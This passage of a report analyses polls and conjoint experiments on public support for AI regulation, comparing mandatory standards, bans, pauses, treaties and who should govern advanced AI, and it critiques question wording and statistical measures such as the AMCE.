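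The ban was many voters' second choice. At least 42% of voters chose it over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. Even if this group included every voter who was unsure between standards and the ban, at least 29% of all voters preferred standards to the ban and the ban to no regulation. The institute similarly interprets the result as a rejection of no regulation more than a call for a ban.

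People also want things from AI that a ban would put at risk. CBS News linked Americans' reluctance to stop AI to hopes for medical and scientific breakthroughs and to competition with China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% said safety should come before staying ahead in innovation and 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, according to El Balad's *استطلاع*, an Arabic news report. At least half of all adults must have said both. Standards appear to serve both aims, whereas a ban would sacrifice competing with China, at least for a time.

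The wording also helped standards. Their description names two disasters they would prevent and mentions no cost, while the description of the ban names no disaster and the description of no regulation mentions no benefit. The institute writes that its central questions included the counterargument to regulation, but the published wording of these three descriptions contains none. The institute also has an interest in the outcome. The AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, a release about a June 2024 survey, describes the institute's mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation.

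Other questions in the June 2026 poll suggest how much wording matters. When the institute gave the lighter option a purpose, such as helping American companies develop AI quickly, 19% chose it. In separate questions, 20% chose "light-touch oversight" over formal review, and 24% chose company-led standards over government-led ones. These shares are all well above the 8% who chose no regulation over guardrails. Between 62% and 69% still chose the stricter option in each question, so the 78% for standards is probably inflated, but a majority does support them.

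Abroad, too, a halt seems to have a smaller lead when the alternative promises benefits. In a poll for Politico, the research firm Public First asked adults in six Western countries whether they wanted to pause AI development to reduce risks or continue it for further benefits. About half chose the pause and 30% to 40% chose to continue, according to Dnews' *Ο φόβος για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη σαρώνει τον πλανήτη*, a Greek news report. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a ban and no regulation, without promising any benefits, only 17% chose no regulation.

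The June poll did not test how much the wording reduced support for the ban relative to standards. About 23 in every 100 voters would have to switch from standards to the ban for the two to tie. Support for the lighter option was 11 to 16 points higher in questions that gave it a reason or a softer name, though those questions also differed in other ways. A fairer description would therefore probably have narrowed the gap without closing it. The institute could test this by describing the ban to a random half of the sample as a way to prevent bioweapons and loss of control, and by mentioning the costs of standards.

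Standards may also have gained support because they looked moderate. People often favour an option that lies between two extremes, and voters had probably seen the option of no regulation twice by the time they chose between standards and the ban. Showing every option at once would measure first choices directly, though it would not remove that tendency. The institute says it presented four approaches together in June 2024, ranging from a pause to free development. It reports that 80% of voters preferred mandatory standards with government certification and 24% preferred self-regulation. Those figures add up to 104%, so they can't both be shares of a single choice among the four.

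Question order is a smaller concern. Earlier questions mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control, which may have raised support for both standards and a ban relative to no regulation. They are unlikely to have shifted support from a ban to standards, since reminders of danger should, if anything, have made a ban more popular.

### When a demand for proof becomes a ban

In the same poll, 82% of voters agreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control them, and 8% disagreed. Like the institute's ban, this statement rules out a kind of system until someone has shown something about it. If their answers are taken literally, 82% of voters endorsed a conditional ban, almost four times the share who chose the institute's ban over standards.

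The difference in scope explains some of this. The ban would apply to the next improvement on existing models, while the statement concerns systems smarter than humans, which a voter may think are far off. The statement also says what companies should do without making anything illegal, and respondents could agree with it without rejecting an alternative. At least 61% of all voters agreed with the statement but did not choose the ban over standards.

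At least 48% agreed with the statement and also chose standards over the ban. These answers can be consistent, because a rule that a developer must demonstrate control before building a system is also a mandatory standard. It resembles requiring approval to train, which is at the strict end of Belfield's sequence of standards. The guardrails option would similarly require models to include protection against escaping human control. Such a requirement works as an ordinary safety rule if developers can meet it, but if none can, enforcing it would keep them from building the systems it covers, as a ban would.

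How restrictive a law the 82% want therefore depends partly on what they believe about the technology. The same rule is a test to a voter who expects companies to demonstrate control next year, but a very long ban to one who expects that to take decades. The institute could have distinguished these voters by asking whether the rule should stay in force if no company had met it after ten years.

### Who should set and enforce the standards

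Voters preferred required review of advanced AI models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The comparison is informative because both options had the federal government test models before release, and the only stated difference was whether companies could refuse. Majorities in both parties chose required review. Support was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 50%, although the institute's age groups contain only about 200 to 400 people each.

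Voters preferred government-led standards to company-led standards by 62% to 24%, after reading that companies understand the technology best and that the risks could affect the public and national security. The government would both write the standards and check compliance under the first option, and companies would do both under the second, so a voter who wanted companies to write the standards and outsiders to enforce them had no suitable answer.

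Such mixed views are common. When Gallup asked who should create rules for AI companies, 54% of Americans named the government, 53% wanted companies to develop a shared set of rules together, and 16% would let each company create its own. People could evidently choose more than one answer, since the total exceeds 100%, and at least 7% chose both government rules and shared company rules. Gallup also found that 72% wanted independent experts to test systems for safety. The 62% in the AI Policy Institute's poll is better evidence of distrust in companies judging themselves than of a desire to exclude industry from writing the rules.

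Barring states from regulating AI was the least popular option in a question about state and federal power, with 16% in favour. Another 20% would let states set their own rules, 50% would let them regulate until Congress passes a federal law, and 14% were unsure. The institute adds the 50% to the 20% and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. But it would be equally valid to add the 50% to the 16% and conclude that 66% would accept an end to state regulation, either now or once Congress acts.

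Few people want states in charge, either. *AI Topline* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure. A federal law that replaced state rules with mandatory standards might therefore be acceptable to many voters who would object to Congress blocking laws such as California's SB 53 without replacing them.

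### Slowing AI as one proposal among eighteen

In *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), Short and Casper tested many more options than the AI Policy Institute's three. They asked 300 working-class adults in California, Illinois and New York how far they supported each of 18 proposals for regulating AI. A majority supported 17 of them. Measures to label AI-generated content were the most popular, with an average of 91% support, and slowing the overall pace of AI development came last with 38%. Across all 18 proposals, 75% of answers were supportive, which implies an average of about 77% for the 17 that had majority support.

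Liberal-leaning respondents supported the rules in 80% of their answers and conservative-leaning respondents in 67%, so a general dislike of regulation is unlikely to explain the low figure for slowing AI. That figure fits the June 2026 result, in which voters liked rules for advanced AI much more than a halt to stronger systems.

The survey is weaker evidence than that agreement suggests. With a random sample of 300, the margin of error on the 38% support for slowing AI would be about 5.5 points, so sampling error alone would be unlikely to explain the lack of a majority in the population Short and Casper sampled. But in March 2025, well before the AI break-ins of 2026, they surveyed only one social class in three states that all voted Democratic in 2024. Respondents also rated each proposal separately, so although slowing AI had the fewest supporters, it might not lose to every other proposal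 in a direct choice.

The proposal to slow AI, like the CBS question about speed, covered all AI rather than just frontier AI, and people may have been reluctant to slow the whole field. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% agreed with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI development, almost twice Short and Casper's figure. AIMS surveyed a national sample two years earlier and used agree/disagree statements, so the gap could come from the sample, the date or the format. Short and Casper's list may also have lowered support for the proposal, since slowing all AI can look crude beside 17 measures aimed at particular harms.

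## Citizens' choices between complete regulatory packages

In the AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions, more respondents chose mandatory standards than a ban. Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment tested three other features that a law has to settle. About 2,000 people in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States compared packages that differed in their aim (strengthening "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"), who wrote the rules (governments or technology firms) and whether the rules were written at the national or international level. The three features varied independently, which made eight possible packages.

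For each of three fields (the workplace, policing and warfare), respondents read a short text on the benefits and dangers of AI, then judged three pairs of regulatory packages. The policing text, for example, gave efficiency and security as benefits, and bias, over-policing and loss of privacy as dangers. None of the pairs concerned frontier AI development, so the results apply to it only if people have the same priorities there. That is plausible, because respondents' priorities were much the same across three very different fields.

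The wording may have tilted responses slightly toward safety, because "people's safety against AI harms" mentions who benefits and "technological innovation in AI" does not. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to offset this by giving concrete examples of AI's benefits in the introductory texts.

### How the AMCE is calculated

Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced the average marginal component effect (AMCE) in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). Respondents chose packages aimed at safety over the package shown alongside about 56.3% of the time, and packages aimed at innovation about 43.8% of the time. The AMCE for safety is the difference, 12.5 percentage points. On average, switching a package's aim from innovation to safety raised its chance of being chosen by that much. Authorship and scope can't explain the gap because both were assigned at random.

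The AMCE understates how often safety won when the two packages actually disagreed about it. The survey software never paired a package with an identical one, so each package had seven possible opponents. Three of them shared its aim and four did not. When both packages aimed at safety, one safety package won and one lost, a win rate of 50%. If *q* is the win rate of safety over innovation, then

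56.3% = (3/7) × 50% + (4/7) × *q*,

which gives *q* ≈ 61%. The same calculation gives government a win rate of between 52% and 53% over technology firms, and international rules about the same over national ones.

Respondents chose the package shown first 55.8% of the time. A package gained more from coming first than from having a government author or an international scope. This order effect doesn't bias the AMCEs, because every feature appeared equally often in both positions.

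### Where the seven countries differ

The table gives the AMCEs in percentage points. An asterisk marks effects that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than firms | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven countries | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
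| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |

The pooled figures weight the seven countries equally, although India and China have far more people than the other five combined. Weighting by population would cut the effect of safety to roughly 5 points and raise the effect of government authorship to about the same. The finding that people care four times as much about safety as about who writes the rules therefore depends on weighting the countries equally.

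Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than any others that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they showed no clear preference for safety over innovation. They did clearly want the government to write the rules. Agreement that "AI requires regulation" can reflect a wish for state control as much as a wish for safer AI, and polls that measure only support for regulation can't distinguish between the two.

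The Indian estimates are imprecise. Lundgren and Tallberg recruited through Dynata's commercial survey panels, which reached few Indians with little education. The survey weights compensate by counting some of these respondents as much as 17 average ones. Without the weights, the preference for safety becomes statistically significant in both India and China, but the unweighted samples overrepresent educated people.

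The preference for government over firms is also fragile because it depended on the order in which respondents judged the fields. Compared with the first field, it was about 4 points stronger in the second and about 3 points stronger in the third. Since the average over all three was 2.9 points, it must have been close to zero in the first. Respondents may have thought harder about who wrote the rules as the survey went on, or repeating the comparison may have created a preference they didn't have beforehand. The preference for safety didn't change significantly with the order.

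Based on the three effects, a safety package that governments write and apply internationally is predicted to beat a random opponent 59% of the time, and an innovation package that firms write and apply nationally 41% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg liken the first to the European Union's AI Act and the second to the current American approach, and conclude that American policy is out of line with what citizens, including Americans, want. Nearly all of that mismatch comes from the policy's aim. Among American respondents, changing only the second package's aim from innovation to safety would raise its predicted win rate from 40% to 57%.

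The mismatch is also smaller than it appears from those percentages. When respondents rated the packages one at a time from 1 to 7, the highest-rated package scored roughly 4.8 and the lowest-rated roughly 4.5, a difference of about a third of a point.

Officials who judge public opinion by the people around them are likely to underestimate the demand for safety. Among highly educated, well-paid managers and professionals, the effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller than among people with none of those three advantages, and the effect of government authorship was 8.6 points larger. Left-wing and right-wing respondents hardly differed, which gave only limited support to Lundgren and Tallberg's prediction that the left would lean more towards government.

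### When most people want the feature that loses support

A feature's average marginal component effect (AMCE) can be negative even if most people favour the feature, because it is an average. Suppose that five people compare packages with two features, a cap on training compute (yes or no) and an overseer (public or private). Three care most about having a public overseer and mildly prefer a cap. The other two care most about having no cap and mildly prefer a public overseer. The table shows how often each package would win against one drawn at random from all four, counting a match between identical packages as half a win.

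| Package | Win rate for each of the three | Win rate for each of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Cap, public overseer | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| No cap, public overseer | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Cap, private overseer | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| No cap, private overseer | 0.125 | 0.625 |

For each of the three, packages with a cap win (0.875 + 0.375)/2 = 0.625 of the time and packages without one win (0.625 + 0.125)/2 = 0.375, so the effect of a cap is +0.25. For each of the two, the averages are 0.25 with a cap and 0.75 without, so the effect is −0.50. The average over all five people is

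AMCE = (3 × 0.25 + 2 × (−0.50))/5 = −0.05.

A cap lowers support for a package by five points, although 60% of these people prefer having one. The two opponents reject the capped package whenever only one of the packages has a cap. The three supporters base their choice on the cap only when both packages have the same kind of overseer.

The package with a cap and a public overseer would beat each of the others in a majority vote, by 3 to 2, 5 to 0 and 3 to 2. If a government took the negative AMCE to mean that the public opposes caps and dropped the cap, three of the five people would like the resulting package less.

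Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) raised this objection against conjoint research in general in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* They showed that an AMCE, which political scientists often take to reveal what a majority prefers, can indicate the opposite even if every respondent is perfectly rational.

Defenders of the AMCE accept the arithmetic but say the measure is still informative. In their view, it measures how a feature changes a package's expected vote share, and it does this correctly in the example, where packages with a cap win 47.5% of the votes on average and packages without one win 52.5%. They also think the AMCE should reflect how strongly people feel, because strong feelings decide votes. Suppose nearly everyone would rather have AI companies file their safety reports in January than in February. Counting the people who prefer each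 month would show overwhelming support for January, but the month would hardly change anyone's choice between two laws, so its AMCE would be close to zero.

A legislator can use the AMCE to judge whether adding a cap to a bill is likely to gain votes when she doesn't yet know which rival bills it will face. To find out whether most people prefer a particular bill with the cap to the same bill without it, she needs a direct comparison of the two.

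The AMCE also depends on which packages the researcher includes, because it averages the effect of one feature over the other features, as de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai describe. If every package in the example had a public overseer, the same five people with the same preferences would produce an AMCE of +0.10 for the cap, because packages would no longer differ on the overseer, which the cap's three supporters care about more.

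### Does a majority prefer safety?

The effect of safety in the seven countries could in principle conceal a majority for innovation. Suppose that every respondent has a firm ranking of the eight packages and consistently prefers either safety or innovation when the other two features are equal. For someone who prefers safety, its effect is then at least 1/7, if it only breaks ties, and at most 4/7, if it comes before everything else. The same limits apply, with a minus sign, to someone who prefers innovation. The smallest share *s* of people who prefer safety that could produce the pooled AMCE satisfies

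(4/7) × *s* − (1/7) × (1 − *s*) = 0.125,

so *s* ≈ 0.38. That would require everyone who prefers safety to put it first and everyone who prefers innovation to care about it least. The corresponding minimum is 51% in the United Kingdom, 49% in Germany and 44% in the United States. A British majority for safety is therefore close to certain on these assumptions, apart from sampling error, while in the other two countries it is only very likely. Careless answers would loosen the limits. About 39% of all respondents failed an attention check, although removing them made the estimated preferences slightly stronger.

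It is much less clear whether most people prefer government to firms. By the same reasoning, the pooled effect of 2.9 points is consistent with anywhere from about 24% to 84% of people preferring government.

Answers to direct questions make a hidden majority for innovation in Germany even less likely. YouGov's *European Political Monthly* asked people in seven EU countries, including Germany, whether effective regulation of AI or encouraging its development mattered more. In each country, between 55% and 73% put regulation first. The question is close to a choice between safety and innovation, though regulation can also serve innovation.

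Lundgren and Tallberg could test this with their existing data. About one in seven of their pairs, or roughly 18,000 choices, should differ only in the aim. The share of those choices that went to safety would show which aim more people prefer when the author and scope are the same. Many conjoint experiments couldn't do this because their packages have so many features that hardly any pairs differ in just one.

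### Which harms make people want a prohibition

The phrase "people's safety against AI harms" does not show which harms respondents had in mind. In *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, Ehret (2022) varied the harms in a 2019 experiment with 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India. Each respondent saw five pairs of AI systems, which the survey called "algorithms", and chose which one in each pair to prohibit. The systems differed in seven features: where people would use them, and whether they put the respondent's job at risk, created jobs, collected data without consent, discriminated, were impossible to understand, or made choices between humans and things.

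The table shows how much some of these features changed a system's chance of being prohibited, in percentage points, compared with a system without that problem or benefit. Asterisks again mark effects that are not significant at the 5% level.

| | Germany | United Kingdom | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 (somewhat high risk) |
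| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7* |
| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3* | +9* | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4* | +2* |

Economic effects mattered in all five countries, while concern about privacy and discrimination varied much more. New jobs roughly offset the risk of job loss. In Germany, respondents were only about 2 points more likely to prohibit a system that both created jobs and put jobs at risk than one that did neither, and in the United Kingdom they were about 3 points less likely. This is surprising because the risk fell on respondents and people like them, while the new jobs would go to society as a whole.

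At least in Europe, good economic effects did not make up for bad ethical ones. Ehret combined the features to predict how people would want whole systems regulated. German respondents were more likely than average to prohibit a system with the worst ethical features, even if it created jobs and threatened none. They were less likely than average to prohibit one with the best ethical features, even if it threatened jobs and created none. The British results were similar but weaker.

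In both experiments, respondents in Germany and the United Kingdom reacted most strongly to harm, while those in China and India reacted less strongly. The experiments took place six years apart and used different panels and wordings, so the contrast probably isn't an artifact of one questionnaire. Chinese respondents' clear preference for systems that create jobs fits Lundgren and Tallberg's suggestion that people in fast-developing countries want growth from AI. But Ehret's experiment averaged fewer than 200 respondents per country, and its Indian respondents were mostly young, urban, educated men.

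Respondents had to prohibit one system in every pair, so even someone who opposes all bans had to pick five systems to ban. The results therefore show which systems people would prohibit first, not whether they would choose to prohibit any. Ehret also asked people how much they approved of each system and found much the same pattern, so the harms seem to lower approval. The features did not include catastrophic ones such as loss of control or help with making a biological weapon. The question was about deploying a system, so the closest real policy is a ban on particular uses of AI, which could leave the development of more powerful models unrestricted.

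### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

The conjoint packages offered only governments and technology firms as rule-makers. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. They asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, and offered a wider choice: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

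"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose something else, more than half chose one of the two kinds of partnership, and the US government and private firms had moderate support. The abstract calls the partnerships the preferred forms of governance, which is true only if the "none of the above" answers are excluded.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion or not wanting to give one. It could equally mean that respondents distrust every body on the list. It was also the natural answer for anyone who thinks nobody should operate such systems, so this group may include supporters of a superintelligence prohibition. Asking respondents why they chose it would have distinguished between these reasons. Few of them can have meant that oversight is unimportant, because that answer was available separately and 78% of all respondents rated the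 importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10.

The question was about operating AI systems as well as overseeing them. Someone may want the US government to set standards for a company's models but not run them, so low trust in the government as an operator is weak evidence against government regulation.

Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit regression to estimate how the odds of each answer, relative to "none of the above", varied with respondents' characteristics and views. For each additional point of importance that a respondent gave to monitoring, the odds of naming a multinational partnership instead of "none of the above" were about 1.23 times higher (the coefficient, a log odds ratio, was 0.208, and e^0.208 ≈ 1.23).

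Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities. A person with odds of 1 is equally likely to choose the partnership or "none of the above". An otherwise similar person who rates monitoring one point higher has odds of 1.23, or a 55% chance of choosing the partnership over "none of the above". If that person rates monitoring five points higher instead, the odds are e^1.04 ≈ 2.83 and the chance is 74%.

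The association is weaker when the comparison is with the US government, whose coefficient for monitoring is 0.111. Each point multiplies the odds of choosing the multinational partnership over the government by only e^0.097 ≈ 1.10. For private firms, the coefficient is −0.097, so people who cared more about monitoring were somewhat less likely to trust companies. These are associations between answers in the same survey, so they don't show that persuading people of the need for monitoring would make them more internationalist.

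The two kinds of partnership attracted different people. How much importance people gave to monitoring made almost no difference to their support for a public-private partnership (coefficient 0.023, indistinguishable from zero). Combining both partnerships into one measure of support for collaboration hides this difference. A consortium of American companies and federal agencies might satisfy many supporters of the public-private partnership but few supporters of the multinational one.

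Some groups were also more likely than others to choose "none of the above". The odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above" were almost three times as high for people in households earning at least $100,000 a year as for otherwise similar people in households earning less than $25,000. They were about two and a half times as high for men as for women. Leaving out "none of the above" responses therefore gives more weight to wealthier people and men.

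In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans did not clearly prefer international rules to national ones, but in the RAND survey, a multinational partnership was one of the two leading choices. These findings are compatible because an option needs far fewer supporters to be popular among six substantive answers than to beat a single alternative. RAND respondents who were more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

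## What people prefer after hearing arguments on both sides

Most of the respondents described so far had only a few sentences of information, so some of them probably answered without holding a real opinion. Consultation surveys try to reduce that problem by briefing people first.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has run two surveys on AI that present arguments on both sides. Its *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) polled 3,610 registered voters in February 2024 and was published that March. Its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) polled 1,202 adults in July and August 2025.

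### One respondent's twenty minutes

Respondents in 2025 first read what AI programs do, who uses them, and that experts expect them to add several trillion dollars to the global economy. They then read about present harms, such as biased decisions and stolen data, and possible future ones, including highly autonomous systems that humans can't control. They also read that other experts think the future dangers are exaggerated. About 31% of respondents had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI.

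The first proposal would require any new AI program that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or whether an insurer pays for treatment, to pass tests run by the government or an approved third party before it could go into general use. She then read ten arguments, alternately for and against, and rated how convincing each was.

| Argument, in the order shown | Convincing, 2024 | Convincing, 2025 | Very convincing, 2025 |
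|---|---|---|---|
| For: government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs | 86% | 83% | 39% |
| Against: act only on evidence of a problem, since caution hurts innovation | 51% | 60% | 20% |
| For: companies cut corners, so some delay is worthwhile | 84% | 84% | 40% |
| Against: industry moves faster and already tests voluntarily | 59% | 64% | 22% |
| For: a faulty program wrongly accused thousands of benefit fraud | 87% | 84% | 47% |
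| Against: existing laws already make companies liable | 56% | 62% | 20% |
| For: insurers used AI to reject valid claims | 87% | 82% | 45% |
| Against: companies that harm customers will lose them | 49% | 59% | 19% |
| For: many AI programs are biased against some groups | 81% | 77% | 33% |
| Against: officials would build their own bias into the tests | 66% | 69% | 25% |

Respondents then read the proposal again, rated its acceptability from 0 to 10, and chose "favor" or "oppose". In 2025, 79% favoured testing and 20% opposed it. Respondents next considered five more proposals, with four arguments on each except government audits, which had none.

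### How support survives a convincing objection

In 2025, between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against testing convincing, but many of them still favoured testing. The objection about biased officials convinced 69%, so at least 48% of all respondents, or about seven in ten of those it convinced, accepted the objection and still favoured testing.

People can believe that testing will slow innovation and still think that safety is worth the delay. On average, 41% of respondents found each argument for testing very convincing, compared with 21% for each argument against. Steven Kull, who directs the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, concludes in its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the public is wary of regulation but more worried about unconstrained AI.

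How convincing people find the arguments is a poor guide to whether they support testing. Between the two rounds, the average share convinced by the arguments against testing rose from 56% to 63%, and the average share convinced by the arguments for it fell from 85% to 82%, but overall support hardly changed. Among Republicans, the share convinced by the arguments against testing rose by 8 points on average and the share convinced by the arguments for it did not rise, yet support for testing increased by 8 points.

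Some people may simply call most arguments convincing, which would be another form of acquiescence. In 2025, independents found both sides' arguments less convincing than members of either party did, as we would expect if some groups agree more readily than others. The 59% to 69% figures probably overstate how many people had serious doubts about testing, and the figures for the other side are probably too high as well.

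The final question also offered no neutral answer, so the 79% overstates how firm support was. Only 70% rated the proposal above 5, the point labelled "just tolerable", so at least 9% favoured testing without rating it above that point. Voice of the People, an organisation that works with the Maryland researchers, cites a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll from April 2025 that did offer a neutral answer. There, 58% agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, 17% disagreed and 24% did neither. Among those who took a side, 77% agreed, close to the Maryland result even though the poll gave respondents no arguments.

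### Mostly about loans and hiring

Few of the Maryland proposals concern frontier AI. The proposals for testing, audits and disclosure of training data apply to programs that make decisions about people, such as a bank's loan-scoring program, which need not use frontier AI. Other proposals deal with deepfakes and autonomous weapons. In the 2024 survey, 74% favoured a federal agency to oversee the development and use of AI in general.

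Only one proposal directly targeted the most powerful systems: an international treaty to regulate "large-scale AI programs". Member countries would agree on rules to ensure that humans could always shut these programs down and that hackers could not misuse them. An international agency would inspect projects for compliance. The treaty would set mandatory standards with international enforcement, but it does not include a pause or a cap.

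The 2025 survey dropped the treaty question, so it provides no direct evidence about public views on restricting frontier development. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) describes a national survey of 2,509 adults in February 2026 that included the question again.

| In favour | February 2024 | July–August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government testing of decision-making AI** | 81% | 79% | 78% |
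| Democrats | 88% | 81% | 82% |
| Republicans | 76% | 84% | 78% |
| **Treaty to regulate large-scale AI** | 77% | Not asked | 77% |
| Democrats | 84% | | 82% |
| Republicans | 71% | | 78% |

Independents were less supportive of testing, with 71% in favour in 2024 and 63% in 2025. In 2024, 71% of them favoured the treaty, the same share as among Republicans.

Between 2024 and 2025, Republicans overtook Democrats in their support for testing, probably in part because the presidency changed hands. Joe Biden's government would have run the tests in the first survey, and Donald Trump's in the second. Support for audits and for disclosure of training data also rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats, but Republican support did not rise for a treaty against autonomous weapons, to be enforced by a UN agency. The researchers switched from registered voters to all adults and changed panel companies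 between the surveys, but neither change seems likely to have moved the parties in opposite directions.

In 2024, respondents heard only one argument on each side of the large-scale AI treaty. The argument for it was that no country can contain a dangerous system alone, and 85% found this convincing. The argument against it was that an international agency would violate national sovereignty and abuse its power to inspect private companies, which 58% found convincing. At least 34% found the opposing argument convincing but still favoured the treaty.

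Support for enforcement seems to extend beyond the United States. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports a conjoint experiment within a survey of 45,135 people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared proposals for international agreements on AI that varied in how many countries took part, who led them, how they were enforced and which problem they addressed. Broad participation mattered most, and people preferred agreements led by the United Nations and backed by some form of enforcement. None of the proposals was specifically about frontier development, although some covered AI risks in general.

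### What a single argument does

A different experiment in the same six countries suggests that support for regulation is easier to weaken than the Maryland results imply. Gallego and Kuo ran the experiment between April and August 2024 and presented their paper, *Preferences over AI Regulation*, at the European Political Science Association in 2025. They tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, and ways to regulate it without government, across several fields including privacy, misinformation, security, discrimination and the replacement of workers.

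All three kinds could change support for regulation in most of the countries. In most fields, mentioning the costs lowered support most. Gallego and Kuo infer that drawing attention to costs can reduce citizens' concern about AI, but their result is about support for regulation. Someone who learns that a rule is expensive may think less of the rule but worry about AI as much as before.

An argument experiment estimates how much one argument changes opinion, while a consultation survey measures what people think after hearing several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people initially support a rule, that hearing about its costs lowers support by 10 points, and that hearing about the risks of AI raises it by 4. If the effects add up, 74% will support the rule after hearing both arguments. The experiment would correctly show that cost is the stronger argument, and the consultation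 survey would correctly show that a large majority supports the rule.

In that example, though, people who hear both arguments are less supportive than people who hear neither, and the Maryland figures show no such drop. The questionnaire for the 2026 state and district surveys, the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), describes testing and the treaty in a sentence or two each, with no arguments. The national survey in the table, which was probably just as brief, found 78% support for testing and 77% for the treaty, almost exactly the same as among earlier respondents after a full briefing.

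The Maryland arguments for testing may have offset the objection about cost. One was that caution might slow innovation but was still better than "cleaning up a huge mess later". A respondent who reads that cost is a reason to oppose a rule, and then reads why the rule is worth the cost, may keep her original view. Alternatively, arguments may have lowered support in 2024, and support without arguments may have been higher then than in 2026. Comparing the surveys can't rule this out, because they were two years apart and used different samples.

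A single survey could settle whether hearing arguments changes people's preferences by randomly assigning respondents to hear no arguments, only those in favour of restrictions, only those against, or both. If people who heard both sides gave the same answers as those who heard none, pollsters could put more trust in short questions. If those who heard both sides were much less supportive, the large majorities in ordinary polls would be partly due to people not having considered the drawbacks.

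### Asking the same people twice

Respondents to the Maryland surveys give their decision only at the end, so the surveys can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Totals can stay stable even when people switch sides, if similar numbers switch in each direction. Respondents also work alone, so they can't question an expert or hear their neighbours' views.

In a deliberative poll, organisers ask a random sample for its views, give participants briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then ask the same questions again. A citizens' assembly usually has members chosen by lot, meets for longer, and ends with joint recommendations.

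There appear to be no published figures comparing participants' views on restricting frontier AI before and after either kind of event. Advocates want governments to hold more of them. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies calls for building public participation into international AI governance, starting with a United Nations dialogue planned for July 2026. He warns that AI governance will otherwise lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash. His argument supports holding assemblies but doesn't help predict whether their members would choose standards, a pause or a ban.

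### Who chooses the briefing

Critics can object that an accurate briefing may still favour one side through the facts and comparisons its organisers chose. The Maryland text compares testing AI to testing new drugs in its description of the proposal, before the arguments begin. Its description of the treaty mentions that more than half of the AI experts in one survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction.

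Also, only the arguments for testing describe identifiable victims. One describes people who lost wages and, in some cases, their homes after a program wrongly accused them of fraud. In 2025, more respondents found this argument very convincing than any other. The opposing arguments are about innovation, markets and bureaucracy, and none describes a patient who dies because testing delayed a useful medical program.

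The Program for Public Consultation says in its 2024 report that experts on each side of the debate reviewed the entire text to ensure that the briefings were balanced and the arguments were the strongest available. The researchers made changes in response. Footnotes in the questionnaire also attribute several objections to critics of regulation, such as the Center for Data Innovation and the Cato Institute, so readers can compare the wording with what opponents wrote.

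These safeguards make deliberate distortion unlikely, but the report doesn't name the reviewers, and a review can still miss something important. The case against the large-scale AI treaty omitted the objection that countries outside it might race ahead, which is central to the debate over restricting frontier AI. The researchers used a similar objection against the autonomous-weapons treaty, and 81% of respondents still favoured that treaty. The AI treaty would therefore probably have kept its majority with the objection included, although people may worry differently about military and commercial rivals.

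Organisers also choose which policies to ask about. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the 2026 questions came from earlier surveys, where the proposals had won support from both parties. This selection makes Americans look more united than they are. None of the three AI surveys offered a pause, a limit on training compute or a prohibition of superintelligence, and respondents judged each proposal separately instead of choosing between them. A respondent who thought the treaty far too weak after the briefing could favour it as better than nothing, or oppose it and be counted with those who wanted no treaty.

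## Limits on training compute, chips and data centres

Pollsters have asked about quantitative caps far less often than about standards or pauses, perhaps because a cap is hard to describe in a sentence. A cap's effect depends on what counts towards the limit, how high the limit is, who reports to whom, and how inspectors would detect violations, so someone could reasonably support one version and reject another.

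### Two draft treaties

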